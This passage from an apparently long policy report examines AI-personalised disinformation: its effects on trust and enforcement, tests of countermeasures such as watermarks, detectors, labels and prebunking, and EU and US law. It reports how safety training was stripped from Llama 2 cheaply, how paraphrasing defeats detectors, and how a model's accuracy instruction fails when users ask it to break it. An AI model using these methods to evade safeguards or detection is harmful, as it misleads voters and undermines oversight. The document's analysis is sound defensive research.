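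Penalties may do harm that does not show up in vaccination figures. Tyler and Mentovich cite research suggesting that appeals to people's own motives become somewhat less effective once people think of compliance as a way to avoid punishment. A government that answers disinformation with fines could keep compliance high for a while but have less goodwill when it next issues advice.

### Whether officials enforce less

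The claim that disinformation leads officials to enforce the law less is the least studied part of the argument, and no experiment described here tests it. The reasoning is partly arithmetic. Tyler and Mentovich observe that coercion fails when a government cannot monitor people, as with everyday mask wearing. If the wardens in Nether Wick can issue 50 fines a week and 100 drivers park illegally, each offender has a 50% chance of a fine. If distrust of the council raises the number of offenders to 200, the chance falls to 25%, although the wardens work as hard as before. Parking illegally then becomes less risky even for drivers who never heard the false story.

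Officials may also believe the falsehood themselves. In June 2022 the three commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary election because they distrusted the voting machines, about which false stories had circulated since 2020. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify the result, and two of the three then complied. One county is weak evidence of a general effect, but the case shows that false beliefs can directly lead officials to refuse a legal duty, without any change in the general public's behaviour.

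An operator who wanted to block certification in a county like Otero would have to convince only two commissioners, whose names and political statements are public. Profiling them would cost a few dollars at the prices Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported. Most doubts about reaching millions of voters do not apply, although the commissioners would still have to be open to persuasion, and a higher authority could overrule them.

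### Incompatible stories about one institution

Personalised disinformation could undermine trust in an institution by telling different groups contradictory stories, which a single public falsehood cannot do. Suppose a friendly account tells tenants in Nether Wick that the town clerk removes tenants from the electoral roll to please landlords, while a different account tells homeowners that the clerk keeps departed tenants on the roll to please the renters' union. If both stories came up at a public meeting, somebody might notice that they conflict. In private messages or chatbot conversations, neither group sees the other's story.

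The clerk also has trouble replying. Officials can't rebut a claim that nobody has shown them, and a public answer to one group may feed the other's suspicion. If the clerk assures tenants that they are all on the roll, homeowners could take it as an admission. Tyler and Mentovich list neutrality among the things people look for in a fair authority, and both stories portray the clerk as biased, but in opposite directions. A survey would then find trust falling in every part of town, much as it would if the clerk were simply bad at the job.

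No experiment described here has tested whether sending different messages to opposing groups can make them distrust the same institution. The Internet Research Agency sent different messages to Black and conservative Americans, but the studies of it described above did not measure this effect. Mauk and Grömping found more polarised beliefs where there was more disinformation, but this does not test the effect either, because a successful campaign of this kind would make opposing groups' views of the institution more alike.

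Operators may not gain much from secretly sending contradictory messages to different groups. In the largest experiments, personal data made conversations only about 5% more persuasive. Those experiments measured how well an argument fitted the listener, not what secrecy adds, so they don't settle the question. A vague story that a clerk takes bribes could also work on both tenants and homeowners, with no contradiction to hide. Neighbours also talk to each other, and one screenshot showing contradictory messages would discredit the source.

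Researchers could test the role of secrecy fairly simply by adapting an existing design. In *Electoral disinformation and trust in electoral authorities*, Carson, Gravelle and Grömping planned an experiment around Australia's 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, in which four groups would see real disinformation about the vote, accurate information from the electoral commission, both, or neither. Researchers could replace the disinformation with LLM-written stories, giving some participants a version that fits their politics and others one common story. They could then show half of those given the tailored version the one written for the other side. If trust recovered among the people who saw both versions, much of the damage to trust would depend on people not seeing what the other side is sent.

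### Other explanations for distrust

People may distrust institutions before they encounter disinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued this about misinformation in general, since people with little trust in institutions are among its heaviest consumers. An Australian study reported in The Conversation's *The real news about fake news* found that people who were satisfied with their democracy saw disinformation as less of a threat than dissatisfied people did. This could be because dissatisfaction makes people notice threats, because worry about disinformation makes them dissatisfied, or both.

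Berlinski and colleagues addressed part of this objection by randomly assigning some people to see fraud claims and others not to. Earlier distrust therefore cannot explain why confidence fell more in the first group. It does help explain who responded, because the effect appeared mainly among people who already supported the politicians making the claims. Distrust and fraud claims most likely reinforce each other. Lavigne and colleagues' finding that Trump supporters saw fewer corrections suggests one way this could happen, since people who avoid mainstream news out of distrust also miss the evidence against the rumour.

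Distrust of institutions can also be deserved. Mauk and Grömping found that people are largely right about electoral fairness, which means that much of the distrust in their data was justified. *Election integrity across Europe* found no such link between perceived and actual fairness in ten countries after European Parliament elections. People's views there depended mainly on whether their side had won, how attached they felt to the institutions, and how populist their attitudes were. The two results are compatible because the 82 elections in Mauk and Grömping's data probably ranged from clean to openly rigged, while standards in the ten European countries varied much less and left voters with less to detect.

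Americans' confidence that votes are accurately cast and counted has declined since 2004, but experts' ratings of how well officials ran elections barely changed between 2012 and 2024, so poor administration is an unconvincing explanation for the overall decline. Elsewhere, an institution's own decisions may do more harm than any rumour. After the annulment, many Romanians had reasons unrelated to disinformation to distrust their constitutional court. Maley, in *Managing electoral disinformation*, lists transparent procedures and existing public trust among the conditions that determine how much damage disinformation does. He judges that disinformation had no significant effect on the outcome of Australia's 2025 election.

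Warnings about disinformation might also lower trust, and people hear many of them. In one archive of television news, the number of clips mentioning misinformation, disinformation or fake news rose from 3,428 in 2013 to 19,032 in 2022. Carson, Groemping and Huang, in *How Australians perceive misinformation threats*, note that people who think they have encountered disinformation can become more cynical about institutions, whether or not they have.

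Two experiments support this worry. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that telling people about deepfakes made them no better at spotting manipulated political videos but more likely to dismiss real ones (*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, 2022). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reported that alarming accounts of disinformation left Americans less satisfied with their democracy and more willing to restrict speech online (*Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, 2024).

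Neither experiment measured obedience to law, and other results suggest that the effect on trust is modest. In the ten European countries, belief in the influence of fake news explained only a little of the link between populist attitudes and doubts about electoral fairness. Schiff and colleagues' participants did not trust the media less after hearing politicians complain about fakes, though one complaint in a survey is much less exposure than years of headlines.

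## Evidence on what reduces the harm

Researchers have tested labels, corrections and warnings on thousands of readers. They know much less about the measures that new laws rely on, such as limits on targeting, partly because platforms hold most of the data needed to evaluate them.

### Instructions and training

A company that controls a product can make it reliably refuse to write disinformation, as Claude and ChatGPT did in the audit of health falsehoods, but an operator can switch to a more permissive model.

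Instructions to be accurate help only if the user goes along with them. Costello and colleagues more than halved GPT-4o's success at promoting conspiracy theories by telling it to use only truthful arguments. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) told GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda, then asked it for propaganda. An automatic detector classed 99% of the resulting articles as propaganda, about as many as without the instruction. The most likely explanation for the difference between the studies is that only Jose and colleagues asked the model to break its instruction. Someone running a real disinformation campaign would do the same or delete the instruction.

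Jose and colleagues had more success with training. They gave Llama 3.1 pairs of articles on the same thesis, one propagandistic and one plain, and trained it to prefer the plain one. It then wrote significantly less propaganda when asked for it. But the detector used to measure this judged style, so a model could pass by stating a falsehood calmly and adding an invented statistic. The persuasion experiments suggest that this might persuade readers at least as well as name-calling.

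The training ran on a single processor. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could train it the opposite way, by rewarding propaganda. Removing a developer's safeguards is cheap too. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues stripped the safety training from a mid-sized Llama 2 model for less than $200. A developer also cannot suspend anyone's access to a model they have downloaded.

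### Detectors and watermarks

Detection software doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but it makes many mistakes. In one test, the method Macko and colleagues used missed half of the machine-written social media posts. Rewording a text makes detection harder. When Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) ran machine-written text through a paraphrasing model, the share that the detector DetectGPT caught fell from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

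A watermark is a hidden signal that the developer's software adds as the model writes. In the design that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, with a new division before each word, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Someone with the key can then count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the test is:

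z = (green words − half of all words) ÷ (half the square root of all words)

If a watermarked model picks green words 65% of the time, a 200-word article would contain 130 of them, for a z-score of 4.2. A human writer would reach that score by chance less than once in 50,000 articles. A 40-word post would contain 26 green words and score only 1.9. A platform that flagged every post scoring that high would wrongly flag about one in 25 human posts of that length, or 40,000 in every million.

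Watermarks can be very accurate on articles but fail on the short comments that many influence operations produce. Paraphrasing weakens them, and an operator who runs an open-weight model can skip the step that adds them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide published in June 2026, reflects some of these limits and calls for reliable marks only "as far as technically feasible".

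Even a perfect watermark would identify only the tool, so a charity's machine-translated leaflet would carry the same mark as a forgery.

### Labels that readers can see

Supporters of visible labels hope that people will be more sceptical if they know a machine wrote a message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Each participant read a message by GPT-4o on one of four policies that few people have firm views about, such as salaries for college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

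On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Messages with the AI label moved people 0.11 points more than messages with no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could therefore have cut the effect by up to about 18%, but there was no sign that it did. It also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 92% of participants believed the label they saw, so disbelief does not explain the result. Older people, however, responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

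The design may have favoured this result. "Expert AI model" is a flattering description that a platform would be unlikely to use. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages, so participants had little reason to discount them. The experiment did not test labels on false messages, which might work differently.

Other studies did find a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people rated identical arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI rather than by a human. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when they thought an AI had written them. But people can rate a message poorly and still change their minds, and Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed. Chen, Kalla and colleagues likewise found that a chatbot was no more persuasive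 when it claimed to be human. On balance, labels probably tell people who wrote a text without making them much harder to persuade.

A covert operator would leave the AI label off. If honest campaigns used labels consistently, readers might start to assume that unlabelled text came from a person.

### Corrections and advance warnings

Corrections can reduce belief in falsehoods. In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Britain, Nigeria and South Africa. The fact-checks lowered belief in the falsehoods by at least 0.59 points on a 5-point scale, while exposure to the falsehoods had raised it by less than 0.07 points. Most of the fact-checks' effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

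Correcting a false belief does not always change related opinions. When Nyhan, Porter and colleagues corrected false claims by Donald Trump, his supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs but liked him about as much as before (*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, 2019). In the experiments on fraud claims described above, corrections also did little to restore confidence in elections.

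An advance warning, or "prebunk", teaches people about a falsehood or a manipulative technique before they meet it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made short videos about techniques such as emotional language and false dilemmas, and ran some of them as YouTube advertisements (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*). Viewers who answered a test question within about a day recognised the technique roughly 5% more often than people who had not seen a video.

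This is a small gain on a quiz, and the field test did not measure whether viewers believed fewer falsehoods. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on games with a similar purpose and found that players mostly became more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. The two experiments on warnings about deepfakes and disinformation described above found similar side effects.

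A warning can be issued before anyone has seen the message, which is an advantage when messages are personalised. But videos that teach people to spot emotional language would do little against a chatbot that calmly mixes false claims with true ones. A warning about a specific falsehood may be more useful if officials can predict the falsehood, as they often can with claims about stolen elections.

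### Messages that only their targets see

Democracies usually counter a false statement by answering it, which requires someone who knows it is false to hear it. If a message reaches only the 50 people most likely to believe it, probably none of them will report it.

Some monitoring groups ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records the advertisements they see. Suppose 2,000 people in an electorate of one million do this. If an operator shows a message to 500 people at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one volunteer sees it. If the operator splits the audience into ten groups of 50 and writes a different version for each, the chance that a volunteer sees any given version is about 10%. Real volunteers are also likely to be unusually interested in politics, so an operator who targets less engaged voters would be harder to catch.

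Public archives can make disinformation in paid messages easier to detect. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to keep every advertisement in a searchable archive, with the advertiser, the payer, the dates, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. Researchers can use the archive to find, for example, an advertiser that told tenants and homeowners opposite things. The archive doesn't show which individuals saw an advertisement or whether it persuaded them, and the named payer can be a front for someone else.

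Archives also leave out ordinary posts, private messages and chatbot conversations. An archive would have listed the Internet Research Agency's advertisements but not its ordinary posts, which spread much further. Platforms do not always keep good archives either. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its archive lacked basic information such as an advertisement's content and who had paid for it.

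### Limits on political targeting

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and disclose who paid, how much, and whether they were targeted (Law Society of Ireland, *EU guidelines on political-ads regulation*, 2025). Online advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if they collected it directly from the person and have that person's explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising.

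These limits probably do little to make messages less persuasive, judging by the experiments on personal data. They make more sense against voter suppression, which depends on targeting.

The largest platforms stopped running political ads in the EU instead of adapting to the rules. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), and Google withdrew too. The monitoring group Who Targets Me argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that this hurt the wrong parties. German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD spent only about €385,000 of this (2.75%), while the Greens spent about ten times as much.

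These figures show which parties lost a tool they used, but not that the advertisements would have won votes. The group's claim that the advertisements' disappearance probably helped shape the 2026 result in Saxony-Anhalt is therefore speculative. *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that campaigns in eastern Germany seemed more varied without the advertisements, but also that the platforms' ranking systems, which reward populism, had become more important.

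Some political advertisements also get past the bans. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found Irish politicians still advertising on Meta in September 2026. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures to enforce the rules on political advertisements and coordinated fake accounts during Hungary's April 2026 election. An advertiser who gets past the ban has presumably not declared the advertisement as political, so it may lack the label that the regulation was meant to guarantee.

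### Removing accounts

Removing coordinated accounts, the defence that CSET favoured, has the further advantage that no official has to rule on whether the posts are true.

The best evidence that removing accounts reduces the reach of misinformation comes from Twitter's removal of about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) found that misinformation then fell among both the removed users and their followers. They could not say how much of the fall the removals caused, because the attack and its aftermath changed what people posted at the same time. Most of the removed users were also probably sincere, so the finding may not apply to paid operators, who can open new accounts the next day, much as new sites soon followed DC Weekly.

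The network of paid local people in Moldova is harder to detect, because their accounts could look entirely genuine. A platform can still check for unusual timing or repeated themes, but it risks removing the accounts of citizens who merely agree with one another.

### European law in December 2026

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | Risk assessments by very large platforms | August 2023 for the first platforms |
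| AI Act, Article 5 | Ban on harmful manipulation by AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Regulation 2024/900 | Political advertising | 10 October 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure that a chatbot is AI, and labels on deepfakes and some text | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| AI Act, Annex III | Extra duties for AI intended to influence voting | 2 December 2027 |

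The EU's ban on manipulative AI covers personalised disinformation only under strict conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm.

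The Commission's guidelines divide harm into three kinds: physical, psychological and financial. A chatbot that persuades a patient to replace antibiotics with garlic would probably meet the conditions for the ban. One that sends a voter to the wrong polling station deceives the voter, but a lost vote does not fit easily into any of the three kinds. A court might accept other kinds of harm, because Recital 29, the official explanation of the ban, introduces these three with the words "in particular".

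The disclosure rules are clearer but easy to avoid. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, developers must ensure that people know they are talking to an AI. Organisations must label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if it is under genuine human review or editorial control, but checking the spelling does not count as review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

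Private individuals acting in a personal capacity are exempt, but someone who regularly earns money from the activity is not. If the Moldovan network had operated inside the EU, its paid members would probably have been covered, but an unpaid enthusiast posting the same text would not. A chatbot with a hidden instruction, like the one Velez and colleagues tested, could also meet the duty to disclose that it is an AI, since its users already knew that.

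The AI Act treats systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. An amendment published by the Council of the EU (2026) set the start date for these duties at December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their developers change the design significantly.

The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, how their services could harm elections and public debate, and to take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks. Independent auditors check their compliance, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The law does not require platforms to remove every falsehood, and much disinformation remains legal. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling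 of risks to the Romanian election.

It is still hard to tell whether these duties work. A study for the European Commission, *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026), concluded that the DSA had not yet made it clearer how well platforms prevent harm from their advertising systems.

### American state laws

More than half of American states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, but courts have struck down some of them, including two California laws that a federal judge rejected in August 2025. One required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and the judge found that it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. The other restricted people from distributing such content around elections, which the judge found violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. One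 of the challengers had made a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice.

Montana's law bans the use of AI to misrepresent a candidate's position in campaign advertisements. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters stopped state officials from enforcing it against a former legislator and a political committee that planned to use AI-generated advertisements (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026). She found that the restrictions probably violated the First Amendment (Ibrahim, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, 2026). The law also requires disclaimers on negative advertisements with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026), which burdens criticism of a candidate but not praise.

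States have more freedom to ban lies about how to vote. The Supreme Court decided in 2012 that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. But in 2018 it said that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Under American law, a false message that Nether Wick's polling station had moved would be much easier to ban than the story about the library chairs. It would also be easier to check, since the electoral office knows where the polling station is.

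### Who decides what is false

A ban on false statements gives someone the power to decide what is true. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces. That December a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for talking about the killings at Bucha. The Russian government's position was that the massacre was staged, a claim that researchers used as an example of disinformation when they tested language models.

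Russia's courts are not independent, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen in France or Ireland. But a vague law is a problem in a democracy too. If people cannot tell in advance what is illegal, cautious critics will say less, and officials can choose whom to prosecute. That undermines the equal application of law, which the ban was supposed to protect. A later government may also use a broad power against the politicians who drafted it.

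Supporters of regulation reply that these are arguments for writing better laws. They also point out that rebuttal can come too late, as it might with a forged recording released two days before a vote. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act is an example of a narrower speech restriction that can be enforced without settling a political argument. It bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, and its drafters defend this as a "closely tailored" limit on expression. The ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people, and developers of general-purpose systems need to take only reasonable precautions.

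France has tried to write a narrow law on political falsehoods. Since 2018 a judge has been able to order action against false online claims in the three months before a national election, and must decide within 48 hours. The claims must be spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, added that both the falsity and the risk to the vote must be obvious. In 2019 two politicians asked a court to order the removal, under this law, of a tweet by the interior minister saying that protesters had attacked a hospital. The court refused because the tweet exaggerated real events and had not been spread artificially.

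This eases concerns about censorship but leaves gaps in protection. A law that requires an obvious falsehood and massive automated distribution would rarely apply to a private conversation with a chatbot, or to 200 versions of a story that each reached a few dozen people. Rules about conduct, such as bans on undisclosed payments and foreign funding, fit these cases better because a court can examine bank records without ruling on the message. Officials could still enforce these rules selectively, so the rules also depend on independent courts.
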